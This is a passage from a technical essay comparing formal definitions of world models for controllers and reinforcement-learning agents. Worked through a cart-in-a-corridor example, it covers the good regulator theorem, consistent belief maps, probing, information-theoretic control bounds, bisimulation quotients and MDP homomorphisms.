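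The models that planners use are no better support for this defence. By a model, Grimm and colleagues mean a table of rewards and transition probabilities, which does not change when the cart moves. The table is a constant function of the cart's state, so it satisfies relation (8) as trivially as "always stay" does. The relation therefore concerns whether the regulator's present condition depends on anything besides the system's, and is not a weak version of the ordinary idea of a model to which one could add further conditions.

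### Beliefs that update consistently

Virgo and colleagues replace the map from system to regulator with a map in the opposite direction. An observer assigns each internal state of the agent a set of environment states, which the observer interprets as the states the agent considers possible. The assigned set has to change over time as a reasonable person's beliefs would.

Let $z$ be the agent's internal state and $a(z)$ the action it takes in that state. After the action, the environment moves from state $s$ to $s'$ and produces a sensor reading $o$, which we can write as $e(s,a) = (s',o)$. The agent then moves to a new internal state $u(z,o)$. Everything is deterministic, and Virgo and colleagues say that the extension to random environments is not obvious. If $B(z)$ is the set of environment states assigned to $z$, then $B$ is a consistent belief map when, for every $z$ and every $o$,

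$$\{\, s' : e(s, a(z)) = (s', o)\ \text{for some}\ s \in B(z) \,\} \subseteq B(u(z,o)).$$

The left-hand side contains every state the environment could now be in, given the earlier beliefs, the action and the reading. The new beliefs must include all of these states. They may include more, which means forgetting some information. If the earlier beliefs ruled out the reading, the left-hand side is empty and the condition holds automatically.

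The agent with the bump sensor has a belief map of this kind (without the lamp, whose flips are random):

| Internal state | Action | States assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | left | all five positions |
| At the wall | right | −2 |
| Returning | right | −1 |
| Home | stay | 0 |

A bump while searching is possible only at −2, so after a bump the agent moves to "at the wall" and the new set of positions is correct. If there is no bump, the cart can't be at position 2, because it has just moved left. The agent has no internal state to record this, so it stays in "searching" with all five positions, which the rule about forgetting allows. The definition therefore gives a sensible result for an agent that isn't a Conant–Ashby model.

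The theorem for this definition does not assume that the regulator is optimal or simple. An observer chooses a good set $G$ of pairs $(z,s)$, the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty set $K$ of pairs that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. Let $B(z)$ be the set of all $s$ for which $(z,s)$ is in $K$. The pair never leaves $K$ exactly when, for every $s$ in $B(z)$, the next environment state is in the set assigned to the next internal state, which is the consistency condition. Since $K$ lies inside $G$, the agent's goal is also met in every situation it takes to be possible. So every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model of its environment, and the converse also holds.

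For the bump-sensor agent, success could mean that the cart is at the centre whenever the agent is in "home". The table then lists exactly the pairs in $K$. But the interpretation depends on the observer's choices, because several sets may serve as $K$ and each gives different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues accept this and hold that a model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent.

Virgo and colleagues also accept that the model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, to which the theorem applies even though it has a single internal state, no sensor and no choice of action. An observer can attribute to the doorstop the belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. Those positions only lead to one another, so the belief never needs to change. "Always stay" on the sloping floor is trivial in the same way. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change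 with each clue, and suggest that most interesting systems lie between the two. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that a designer should begin by building a model. They make the triviality objection explicit but don't resolve it, because they leave open how to measure where a system lies between the doorstop and the detective.

There is a further difficulty with the agents that reinforcement learning usually studies. Suppose every sensor reading completely reveals the environment's new state, and the agent discards its old internal state and encodes the reading afresh, so that $u(z,o) = \phi(o)$. Let $B(z)$ be the set of all states that $\phi$ sends to $z$. After a reading $o$, the environment must be in state $o$, which belongs to $B(\phi(o))$ by definition. The condition therefore holds for every encoder, including one drawn at random. The beliefs attributed to such an agent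 change from step to step, unlike the doorstop's.

The same argument works if the observer attributes a model of the wrong environment to the agent. The observer could interpret the corridor agent as having a model in which "left" moves the cart right and "right" moves it left. The belief map would still be consistent, because each new reading overrides the model's prediction.

The condition is harder to satisfy when the sensor provides less information. With no sensor, the next internal state depends only on the present one. If $B(z)$ is again the set of states with latent $z$, consistency requires that the agent's action take all states in $B(z)$ to states that share a latent. This is the requirement that $\phi$ preserve transitions, restricted to the agent's own actions. The map to position again satisfies it, and the map to the optimal action again fails. One could still attribute vaguer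 beliefs to such an agent. The vaguest map, which assigns every environment state to every internal state, is consistent for any agent. So what the definition tests depends on how much the agent has to predict for itself, and it tests nothing for an encoder that sees the full state at every step.

### Models that a simple probe can read

Another approach is to ask what one can recover from the latent. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) bases its definition on probing, which means training a simple function to read some feature of the world from a network's internal activity.

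They begin with a world $W$ and an observation function $\alpha$ that turns the world into input data $X$. A network maps the data to outputs $Y$, and one can split it at some layer into an encoder $f_1: X \to Z$ and a remainder $f_2: Z \to Y$. The latent $Z$ contains a world model $M$ if there are functions $m_1: W \to M$ and $g: Z \to M$ such that

$$m_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

Reading $M$ from the latent with the probe $g$ gives the same result as computing it directly from the world $W$. For a robot vacuum cleaner, $W$ might be a real living room and $M$ the robot's location on a floor plan.

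Without restrictions this would be as weak as relation (8). One could choose any $g$ at all and define $m_1$ as whatever comes out. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. The probe $g$ is typically linear, and $m_1$ might be something that a person can readily understand. They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases, where "simple" means comparable in simplicity to the probe:

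| Term | Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No simple $h: X \to M$ satisfies $h = g \circ f_1$ | models easily read from the input |
| Emergent | No simple $h: Y \to M$ satisfies $h \circ f_2 = g$ | models easily read from the output |
| Causal | For some feature $q: Y \to Q$ of the output and some $m_2: M \to Q$, $q \circ f_2 = m_2 \circ g$, and $q \circ f_2 \circ f_1$ is not constant | models that make no difference to the output |
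| Causally complete | Some $m_2: M \to Y$ satisfies $m_2 \circ g = f_2$ | models that leave part of the output undetermined |

Li and colleagues illustrate causality with a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activity of one neuron matched the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed the neuron's activity at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. The neuron is a causal world model, but not a causally complete one, because the reviewer's sentiment doesn't determine the next character.

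In the corridor, suppose the input consists of two numbers, the position $p$ and the lamp's setting, and "simple" means linear. A latent that holds $p$ contains a model of the position, but not a learned one, because $p$ is already in the input. If the latent also holds the distance from the centre, $|p|$, its model of the distance is learned, because no linear function of the input gives the distance. This model is also emergent, since one can't tell from the command "left" whether the cart is at 1 or 2. But it isn't causal if the rest of the network computes the command from $p$ alone. Setting the second number to 0 while $p$ is 1 would then leave the command unchanged. This is easy to miss on ordinary inputs, because the agent stays exactly when the distance is 0. Li and colleagues therefore recommend tests with latents that no real input produces.

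Whether a model counts as learned also depends on how the designer codes the input. If the input were ten switches, one for each state, every function of the state would be linear in the input, so no model could qualify.

The conditions exclude some trivial models that relation (8) admits. A constant rule has a constant output, so it can't contain a causal model. But the emergence condition also tends to exclude abstractions that keep only what decisions require. If a latent has just three values, one for each command, then anything one can read from the latent can also be read from the command, with a probe about as simple. The smallest latent that suffices for steering therefore can't contain an emergent model. This is presumably acceptable to Li and colleagues, who want to find models that the network didn't need for its task. But it means that the more closely an abstraction fits the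 decision, the less likely it is to qualify as a model.

Random encoders remain a problem. If each of the ten corridor states is given a latent made of ten random numbers, the ten lists are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear probe can read any function of the state from them, including the distance from the centre. By the conditions in the table, the random latent then contains a learned model of distance. As a control for cases in which $X$ and $Z$ have very different dimensions, Li and colleagues suggest replacing $f_1$ with a random function $f_{\text{random}}: X \to Z$ and looking for a simple $g'$ such that $g' \circ f_{\text{random}} = g \circ f_1$. If no such $g'$ exists, the trained encoder is probably contributing something. In this corridor a suitable $g'$ always exists, so being able to read the distance from a ten-dimensional latent shows nothing about training.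 The control becomes informative when there are many more states than dimensions.

Even with the control, the definition covers only the present state. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work, so a latent may contain a learned, emergent and causal world model without preserving transitions.

### Information used in control

Where these definitions return a yes or a no, one can also measure how much a regulator's response depends on the system. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare controllers that act on information about the system with controllers that act blindly, which engineers call closed-loop and open-loop control. Let $S$ be the system's starting state, $R$ the regulator's response and $S'$ the final state. The mutual information $I(S;R) = H(S) + H(R) - H(S,R)$ is the number of bits that the response reveals about the starting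 state, and it is 0 if the two are independent. The theorem is

$$H(S) - H(S') \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(S;R),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction in entropy that a blind controller can achieve. Each bit of information can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what is possible blindly. Their simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. A blind controller can't reduce the entropy at all, because flipping an unknown bit leaves it unknown. A controller that knows the bit can always turn it into 0.

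The reasoning behind the bound is short. As Touchette and Lloyd observe in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, once a controller has chosen its response, it is in the position of a blind controller that faces a narrower range of starting states. For each response, the entropy can then fall by at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$, so on average

$$H(S \mid R) - H(S' \mid R) \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{open}}.$$

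Since $H(S \mid R) = H(S) - I(S;R)$, and $H(S' \mid R)$ is never larger than $H(S')$, the theorem follows.

For this argument, $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ must be the maximum over all starting distributions, not just the actual one. Suppose carts start equally often at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the regulator has two winches, one that pulls any cart on the left to the centre and one that does the same on the right. A blind regulator can clear only one side, which reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A regulator that knows the side, which takes 1 bit of information, reduces it from 2 bits to 0. If $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ were the 0.5 bits that blind control achieves with these carts, the bound would be false, because it would allow a reduction of only 1.5 bits.

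In the flat one-shot corridor, without the lamp, the best regulator removes all 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the cart's position. A blind regulator can remove at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, which it does by choosing "drive left" when carts start equally often at −2, −1 and 0. Any regulator that removes all the uncertainty must therefore use at least 0.74 bits of information. The best regulator uses 1.52, so the bound is correct but loose. On the sloping floor, "always stay" removes all 2.32 bits blindly, so the bound is zero, and the regulator uses no information.

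This improves on relation (8) in two ways. The constant rule gets a score of 0 instead of a pass, and the bound applies to mediocre regulators as well as to the best ones. But the amount of information a regulator uses is a poor measure of how well it uses it. A regulator that drives every off-centre cart into the nearer wall uses 1.52 bits, as the best regulator does, but it leaves an entropy of 1.52 bits, while the best one leaves none.

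For encoders the same gap is more serious. Suppose a cart is equally likely to be at any of five positions. One latent groups the positions by optimal action and another groups them by optimal value. Both divide the positions into two pairs and a single one, so each carries 1.52 bits about the cart, but only the first is enough to steer it.

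## Bisimulation quotients: merging states that behave alike

Bisimulation sets a condition on which states may be grouped together, which a count of bits does not. The idea comes from the theory of concurrent processes in computer science, where two states are equivalent if each can match the other's transitions and the matched transitions again lead to equivalent states. Givan, Dean and Greig extended it to decision processes in 2003 by adding rewards, and *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) restates their definition.

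Sort the states of an MDP into groups. The grouping is a bisimulation if, for any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same group, every action $a$ and every group $C$,

$$r(s,a) = r(t,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in C} p(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} p(s' \mid t,a).$$

The first condition requires the two states to have equal immediate rewards. The second requires them to have equal chances of moving to each group, though they may move to different states within it. Whether two states can share a group therefore depends on how the other states are grouped.

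Ferns and colleagues write the definition with "if and only if", which would also require a bisimulation to merge any two states that meet the conditions. Keeping each of the ten corridor states in its own group would then not count as a bisimulation, because position 1 with the lamp on and position 1 with the lamp off meet the conditions. The results below need only the one-way version, which requires merged states to meet the conditions. Both versions give the same coarsest bisimulation, which merges as much as the conditions allow. Its groups are the states of the bisimulation quotient.

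### From ten states to five

To find the coarsest bisimulation, one can start with all the states in a single group and split a group only when two of its members violate a condition. This procedure is called partition refinement. In the corridor it takes three rounds of splitting:

| Round | Reason for splitting | Groups of positions | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2} | 1 |
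| 1 | only the centre earns a reward | {0}, {−2, −1, 1, 2} | 2 |
| 2 | "left" enters the centre from 1, "right" enters it from −1, and no action does from ±2 | {0}, {−1}, {1}, {−2, 2} | 4 |
| 3 | "left" enters group {1} from 2 but not from −2 | each position alone | 5 |

A fourth round splits no groups. Each group still contains two states, one for each setting of the lamp. Whether the lamp is on or off at position 1, "left" leads to the centre with the lamp on or off, each with probability one half. Both destinations belong to the same group, so the chance of entering that group is 1. The designer never has to declare the lamp irrelevant. Since the lamp was the only source of chance in the corridor, the five-state quotient is deterministic.

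Ferns and colleagues say this procedure takes on the order of $|A||S|^3$ operations, which is a problem when there are many states. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) adapts methods for shrinking automata to work on states described by variables. Its algorithm finds the coarsest suitable refinement of any starting partition, not only the one that puts every state in a single group, and it doesn't have to list every state.

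Merging bisimilar states loses nothing an agent needs to act well. If value iteration starts with a guess of 0 for every state, the guesses are equal within each group. The next guess depends only on rewards and on the chances of entering each group, which are the same for all members, so the guesses stay equal at every later step. The optimal value and the value of each action must then be equal throughout a group. An agent that sees only the cart's position can therefore choose as well as one that also sees the lamp.

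The quotient does not merge positions −1 and 1, although they are mirror images, because "left" must have the same effect in both states for them to be merged. MDP homomorphisms do not have this requirement.

### The map and the system it leads to

As a function of the state, the quotient map satisfies relation (8), like any other fixed encoder. Unlike most encoders, it also satisfies a stochastic version of the machine homomorphism (3), with the mappings on inputs and outputs leaving actions and rewards unchanged. If $\phi$ sends each state to its group, the quotient has rewards $\bar r$ and transition probabilities $\bar p$ such that

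$$\bar r(\phi(s),a) = r(s,a), \qquad \bar p(C \mid \phi(s),a) = \sum_{s' \in C} p(s' \mid s,a).$$

In a deterministic system the sum is 1 for the group that contains the next state and 0 for all others, so the second equation becomes the left-hand equation of (3).

*Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* proves, for many types of transition system, that a quotient map is a homomorphism exactly when the grouping is a bisimulation. For an MDP, if $\bar r$ and $\bar p$ exist, any two states in a group must have the rewards and chances of entry that $\bar r$ and $\bar p$ give for that group, so they agree. Conversely, if all members of each group agree, one can define $\bar r$ and $\bar p$ by copying any member's numbers.

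In the corridor, bisimulation is a much stricter condition than relation (8). The ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and the map from states to groups always satisfies relation (8), but only 32 of the groupings are bisimulations. A bisimulation can't merge different positions, so the only choice is whether to merge the two lamp settings at each of the five positions, which gives $2^5$ possibilities. One of the 32 merges nothing, so the identity function, which johnswentworth thought made a silly model, also meets the stricter condition.

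An agent can also meet the homomorphism condition without storing the smaller system. The condition requires only that such a system exist, with the latents able to serve as its states. The same work shows that this is equivalent to model-irrelevance, a condition that mentions only the encoder. Suppose an agent encodes the cart's position and looks up a command in a list of five. Its encoder preserves transitions, but nothing in the agent predicts that "left" leads from position 2 to position 1. The quotient system, with its $\bar r$ and $\bar p$, is a model in the planner's sense, while the quotient map alone gives a description of the present from which such a model could be built.

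Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, arrive at a similar equivalence while looking for efficient simulated worlds in which to test AI agents. They want the simplest simulation that no agent could distinguish from the full one. They describe a simulation as a transducer, a machine whose internal state and input determine the probabilities of its output and next state. A reduction maps its states onto those of another transducer, leaving inputs and outputs unchanged and preserving the probabilities. They state that a map is a reduction if and only if the grouping it induces is a bisimulation.

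As printed, their definition of bisimulation is slightly too weak for this, because it compares the probabilities of outputs and of next groups separately. For example, suppose a machine in state $s$ prints either red forever or green forever, with equal chances. In state $t$, it prints either red once and then green forever, or green once and then red forever, also with equal chances. Both states give the same probabilities for the first colour and the same probabilities for the next group, but you can tell them apart by whether the second print matches the first. The definition has to compare the joint probabilities of output and next group. The corridor doesn't have this problem, since the state determines the reward.

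The same machine illustrates a limit that Rosas and colleagues do point out. Without state $t$, the machine has three states: $s$, endless red and endless green. Bisimulation can't merge any of them. But a machine with only the last two states, started in one or the other at random, prints the same sequences with the same probabilities as the larger machine started in $s$. Bisimulation merges states that behave alike, but it keeps a state like $s$, whose behaviour is a mixture of the others'. The quotient is therefore the smallest system that merging can produce, but it need not be the smallest that behaves the same. Rosas and colleagues show that allowing negative "probabilities" makes it possible in general to reach that smallest size, but one can't then run the result as a simulation.

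### Where the optimal regulator's grouping falls

The good regulator theorem doesn't lead to a bisimulation. The best regulator's three groups (left side, centre and right side) fail the second condition, because the action "right" leads to the centre from −1 but not from −2.

One could still build a three-state system by averaging. If both positions on the left count equally, "right" reaches the centre with probability one half, and the value $v$ of the left group satisfies $v = 0.9\,(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5\,v)$, which gives about 8.18. The true values are 9 and 8.1. Heading for the centre is still the best plan, so the averaged system steers correctly. But it predicts badly, because it gives a cart a one-in-four chance of still being on the left after two "right" commands, when every real cart has reached or passed the centre by then.

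Li, Walsh and Littman arranged such groupings in a hierarchy in 2006, and Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what they proved. The hierarchy uses action values. The value of an action in a state under a policy is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action once and follows the policy afterwards. From finest to coarsest, the five levels are:

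| What merged states must share | Groups in the corridor | Planning in the merged system | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of entering each group (model-irrelevance) | 5 | optimal | converges, optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | 5 | optimal | converges, optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | 5 | optimal | converges, optimal policy |
| Best action and its value | 5 | optimal | may not converge, but the resulting policy is optimal |
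| Best action (policy-irrelevance) | 3 | can be suboptimal | can converge to a suboptimal policy |

Q-learning estimates the optimal action values from experience, without a table of transition probabilities. At the fourth level, it converges if the agent's behaviour stays fixed while it learns. Bisimulation belongs in the top row and the best regulator's partition in the bottom row. The first four levels coincide in the corridor because positions 1 and 2 have the same best action but different values for that action.

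Jong and Stone introduced the bottom level, policy-irrelevance, as a way to use policies learned in one domain to discover which features an agent can ignore in similar ones. A simple example shows how it fails in planning. Suppose a bottle of juice is either full or empty. Selling it ends the process and earns 5 if it is full and 1 if it is empty. Drinking from a full bottle earns 2 and empties it, and drinking from an empty one earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, drinking a full bottle and then selling it is worth only $2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.9$, so selling is best in both states and policy-irrelevance allows merging them. If the merged system weights both states equally, selling earns 3 on average, while drinking earns 1 on average and leaves the state unchanged. Drinking forever therefore appears to be worth $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. A planner that uses this system drinks and never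 sells the bottle, so it earns 2 from a full bottle instead of 5.

Walsh and colleagues separate the lower levels with a small grid world that has four state variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the present colour, while the penalty for changing the counter is fixed. To preserve all optimal action values, an abstraction needs the colour and both coordinates, because the penalty for changing the colour is part of that action's value even if the agent should never take it. To preserve only the best action and its value, an abstraction needs just the two coordinates. One coordinate is enough to preserve the best action alone, but planning with it gives a suboptimal policy when they transfer the abstraction to related worlds.

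Policy-irrelevance can still be useful despite these results. Walsh and colleagues note that methods which search directly among policies may work with it. The corridor's three groups allow 27 deterministic policies, and trying each one on the real cart would reveal the one that steers perfectly. The grouping is enough to carry out a good policy and to find one by trial, but not, in general, to work one out in advance. Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that the best command can be a function of the state, which is no reason to expect more than the bottom level.

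### Quotients that keep nothing, or the wrong thing

If every state of the corridor earned the same reward, the first round of refinement would split nothing. Every action would lead from the single group to itself with probability 1, so the second condition would hold as well. The quotient would have one state, in which "left", "right" and "stay" all do nothing. The map onto this quotient satisfies the homomorphism equations exactly, but it is a constant function, like the rule "always stay", so the stricter definition can be as trivial as relation (8).

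Ferns and colleagues give a similar example with four states and one action. All four states merge if none of them earns a reward. If one state earns any reward, however small, it gets a group of its own, and the others can share a group only if they have exactly the same chance of reaching it.

One could accept the one-state quotient on the grounds that an agent with nothing to gain or lose has nothing to model, but bisimulation also preserves differences in reward that no decision can change. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the lamp is on and 0 otherwise, wherever the cart is. The first round separates "on" from "off", and no further split follows, since every action leads to each setting with probability one half. The agent can't influence the lamp, so every policy is optimal, including a constant rule. The resulting two-state quotient drops the cart but keeps the lamp, because the lamp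 predicts the reward.

The quotient therefore depends on what the designer requires it to preserve, which need not be a reward. In *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Nixon (2026) fixes a family of controllers with limited memory and a limited number of steps, and merges two histories of observations if no controller in the family could tell them apart by acting and observing what follows. Each family has one smallest quotient, unique up to the names of its states, and restricting the family makes the quotient coarser. The same environment thus has many quotients, each of which preserves transitions relative to a different family of controllers.

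### Approximate bisimulation

A small difference in transition probabilities is enough to stop two states from merging. Suppose the cart's wheels slip once in a hundred moves when the lamp is on, leaving the cart where it is, and never slip when the lamp is off. "Left" then leads from position 1 to the centre with probability 0.99 with the lamp on and 1 with it off, so the quotient goes back to ten states. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstractions don't reduce the number of states where no two situations are exactly alike. Ferns and colleagues note that transition probabilities usually come from estimates, so a small error can separate states that are in fact bisimilar.

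Their remedy is to replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance between states. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the distance is the smallest solution of

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big[\, c_R\,|r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + c_T\, K_d\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a),\, p(\cdot \mid t,a)\big) \Big].$$

The positive weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to at most 1. The Kantorovich distance $K_d$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, one computes it by starting with a distance of 0 between all states and applying the formula repeatedly. Two states end up at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

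If every state in a group $C$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen central member, and $\gamma \le c_T$, then averaging rewards and transitions over the group gives a system whose optimal values obey

$$|v^*(C) - v^*(s)| \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{c_R(1-\gamma)} \qquad \text{for every } s \text{ in } C.$$

In the corridor with slipping wheels, take $c_R = 0.1$ and $c_T = 0.9$. The two lamp settings at a given position differ only in where 1% of the probability goes, so their distance is at most $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$. Merging them gives five states again, and the bound guarantees values within 1.8 of the true ones. Ferns and colleagues derive a sharper bound from average distances, which gives 0.45. The actual error is less than 0.005 in every state, so both bounds hold but are very loose.

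The optimal regulator's partition does badly on this measure. In the original corridor, positions 1 and 2 are at distance 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. If an agent chooses "left" and then "stay" forever, a cart from position 1 collects the reward in every later step and a cart from position 2 never does. The distance counts this difference even though no sensible agent would stop at position 1. The bound for merging the two positions is 180, which is uninformative because values never exceed 10. By the standard of bisimulation, this partition isn't even approximately a model.

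Being a model becomes a matter of degree in one sense, since $\varepsilon$ measures how far a grouping falls short of preserving rewards and transitions. But $\varepsilon$ depends on the size of the rewards and on the weights. If the reward at the centre were 0.001 instead of 1, all the distances in the corridor would shrink by a factor of a thousand and the one-state system would count as a close approximation, although the cart would move just as before.

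A tolerance also doesn't determine a unique model. State $s$ can be within $\varepsilon$ of $t$, and $t$ within $\varepsilon$ of $u$, while $s$ and $u$ are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, so the groups depend on which states one picks as their centers. The exact quotient is unique and fairly quick to compute. *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proves that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard under the paper's own measure of closeness, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

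Rosas uses the choice of tolerance to organise learning. He bounds the error in an agent's values by the sum of two terms, divided by $1-\gamma$. The first term measures how far the agent still is from solving the abstract problem, and the second measures how much the abstraction distorts the real problem. The agent begins with a coarse abstraction and refines it when the first term has fallen to the size of the second, since further practice at that resolution would gain little.

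His random encoders show that this degree does not measure how close an abstraction is to being a Conant–Ashby model. Suppose an encoder reserves two labels for each position in the corridor and chooses between them by coin toss. The labels still identify the position, so the abstraction error is 0, but relation (8) fails because the state no longer determines the latent. A deterministic encoder that assigns all ten states to one latent satisfies relation (8), but has the largest abstraction error any grouping can have.

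## MDP homomorphisms: merging states whose actions correspond

Bisimulation can't merge the mirror-image positions −1 and 1, because "left" has opposite effects in them. An MDP homomorphism can, because it can rename actions differently in each state. Rosas gives the example of walking. "Advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left one is on the ground, and the left leg when the right one is. The two situations can't be merged without renaming the commands, because "move the right leg" does something different in each.

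Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines a homomorphism as a map $\phi$ from states to abstract states, together with a separate map $g_s$ for each state $s$, which gives every action in $s$ its new name. For every state $s$, action $a$ and group $C$ of merged states, the abstract system's rewards and transition probabilities must satisfy

$$\bar r(\phi(s), g_s(a)) = r(s,a), \qquad \bar p(C \mid \phi(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s' \in C} p(s' \mid s,a).$$

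These are the equations of the bisimulation quotient with $g_s(a)$ in place of $a$. The definition also requires $\phi$ and each $g_s$ to be surjective, so at least one real state maps to each abstract state, and at least one action in $s$ maps to each action available in $\phi(s)$.

### The corridor by distance

Let $\phi$ send each of the ten corridor states to the cart's distance from the centre. At positions 1 and 2, "left" becomes "toward" and "right" becomes "away". At −1 and −2 it is the other way round. At position 0, left and right both take the cart to distance 1, so both become "away", and there is no action called "toward". "Stay" keeps its name everywhere. The abstract system has three states:

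| Distance | Reward | Toward leads to | Stay leads to | Away leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | not available | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both equations hold in all ten states, so this is an MDP homomorphism. It reduces thirty state-action pairs to eight. At distance 2, "stay" and "away" both leave the cart at the wall, so giving them a single name would reduce the eight to seven.

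A designer doesn't need to notice the symmetry beforehand. Ravindran adapts Dean and Givan's partition refinement to sort pairs of states and actions instead of states alone. In the corridor, it first separates the pairs at the centre, which earn a reward, from the others. Among the others, only "left" from 1 and "right" from −1 enter the centre, so these two pairs form their own block. Two states belong together if their actions fall into the same blocks, whatever the actions are called. Positions 1 and −1 each have an action in the new block and positions 2 and −2 do not, so the states are now grouped by their three distances from the centre. Further splitting separates some pairs but no more states.

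Ravindran and Barto's *Approximate Homomorphisms* gives the example of a square grid with the goal in one corner. The grid is symmetric about a diagonal, so going east from a cell on one side corresponds to going north from its mirror image. No two cells can merge unless the actions are renamed.

### Comparison with the 1970 definition

Ravindran reaches this definition as Conant and Ashby reached theirs, by going from groups to the machines of Hartmanis and Stearns. Conant and Ashby's equation (4) already allowed the renaming of actions to depend on the state in 1970, though Ravindran and Barto call this "a key innovation". With the correction suggested earlier, (4) reads $h_1[\delta(s,i)] = \delta'[h_4(s,i)]$, where $h_4$ maps a state and an input of the first machine to a state and an input of the second.

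Equation (4) is for deterministic machines and has no counterpart to the reward equation. More importantly, it doesn't require the state that $h_4$ gives to be $h_1(s)$, so almost anything satisfies it. For example, suppose a counter shows 0, 1 or 2 and has one button, which advances it by one and returns it from 2 to 0. Suppose also that we leave out the lamp and assign each cart position one of these numbers at random. If an action takes the cart to a position with the number 2, $h_4$ can send the starting position and that action to "the counter shows 1 and someone presses the button". The other numbers work the same way. The equation then holds for every position and action, although the counter has nothing to do with the corridor.

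An MDP homomorphism excludes the counter because the abstract state $\phi(s)$ cannot depend on the action. The command "stay" leaves the cart's number unchanged, but pressing the button always changes the counter's number.

This requirement is still not enough unless each $g_s$ also reaches every available action. We can group the positions by side (left, centre and right), as the optimal regulator does. On the left and right, we rename actions by their result, as "enter the centre" or "remain on this side", and at the centre we keep the original names. Both equations of the homomorphism then hold for every state and action. But the right side has an action "enter the centre" that a cart at position 2 can't carry out in one step. The grouping by side is therefore not a homomorphism, and no other renaming makes it one, because a cart can reach the centre in one step from position 1 but not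 from position 2.

### Side and distance

The optimal regulator's map and the homomorphism both have three values, but the regulator's map records only which side of the centre the cart is on, and the homomorphism records only its distance from the centre. If all five positions are equally likely, each carries 1.52 of the 2.32 bits about the position. They share 0.72 bits, the information about whether the cart is at the centre. Each also carries 0.8 bits that the other lacks, because in the four off-centre positions the regulator's map adds one bit (left or right) and the homomorphism adds a different one (near or far).

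The best action depends on which side of the centre the agent is on, so the abstract state does not determine it. If an agent that sees only the distance stays at the centre and otherwise chooses left or right with equal probability, its values are 7.12 at distance 1 and 5.83 at distance 2, compared with optimal values of 9 and 8.1.

On the latent reading of Conant and Ashby's definition, where the regulator's events are its internal states, the distance qualifies as a model because it is a function of the system's state. On the action reading, the events are commands, and the agent needs the action maps as well. They turn a policy $\bar\pi$ for the abstract system into a policy $\pi$ for the real one, which Ravindran calls lifting:

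$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\bar\pi(g_s(a) \mid \phi(s))}{n_s(a)}.$$

Here $n_s(a)$ is the number of actions in state $s$ that share $a$'s new name. The optimal abstract policy is "toward" at distances 1 and 2 and "stay" at 0. Lifting it gives "left" at positions 1 and 2 and "right" at −1 and −2. If an abstract policy chose "away" at distance 0 with probability 0.4, the lifted policy would choose "left" and "right" with probability 0.2 each. Ravindran notes that any other division of the 0.4 would also work, and that the equal division only makes the lifted policy unique.

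The lifted policy uses exactly as much information as the optimal regulator, 1.52 bits. To choose between "toward" and "stay", the agent needs only the 0.72 bits about whether the cart is at the centre. To turn "toward" into a real command, it also needs the 0.8 bits about which side the cart is on. The abstract system needs the difference between distances 1 and 2 to predict when the cart will arrive, but the agent doesn't use it to steer.

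Whether a command depends on the side also depends partly on where one draws the line between regulator and system. Suppose the motor in the one-shot corridor accepted the command "go to the centre" and worked out the direction itself. A regulator that always gave this command would be optimal and a constant function of the state. The motor would be using the information about the side, and Conant and Ashby would count the motor as part of the system, like the hunter's gun. Renaming the best action in each state "best" would have the same effect in any task. A homomorphism limits such renaming, because actions with the same name in merged states must earn equal rewards and have equal chances of entering each group.

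### Why lifted optimal policies are optimal

Ravindran proves that if a policy is optimal in the abstract system, then the lifted policy is optimal in the real one. The proof first shows that every action has the same optimal value as its abstract counterpart:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \bar Q^*(\phi(s), g_s(a)).$$

Merged states have equal optimal values for the same reason bisimilar states do, except that the actions are renamed. Corresponding actions have the same rewards and the same chances of entering each group, so if the optimal values match with some number of steps remaining, they also match with one more. An optimal abstract policy chooses only actions with the highest value in each abstract state, so the lifted policy chooses only actions with the highest value in each real state.

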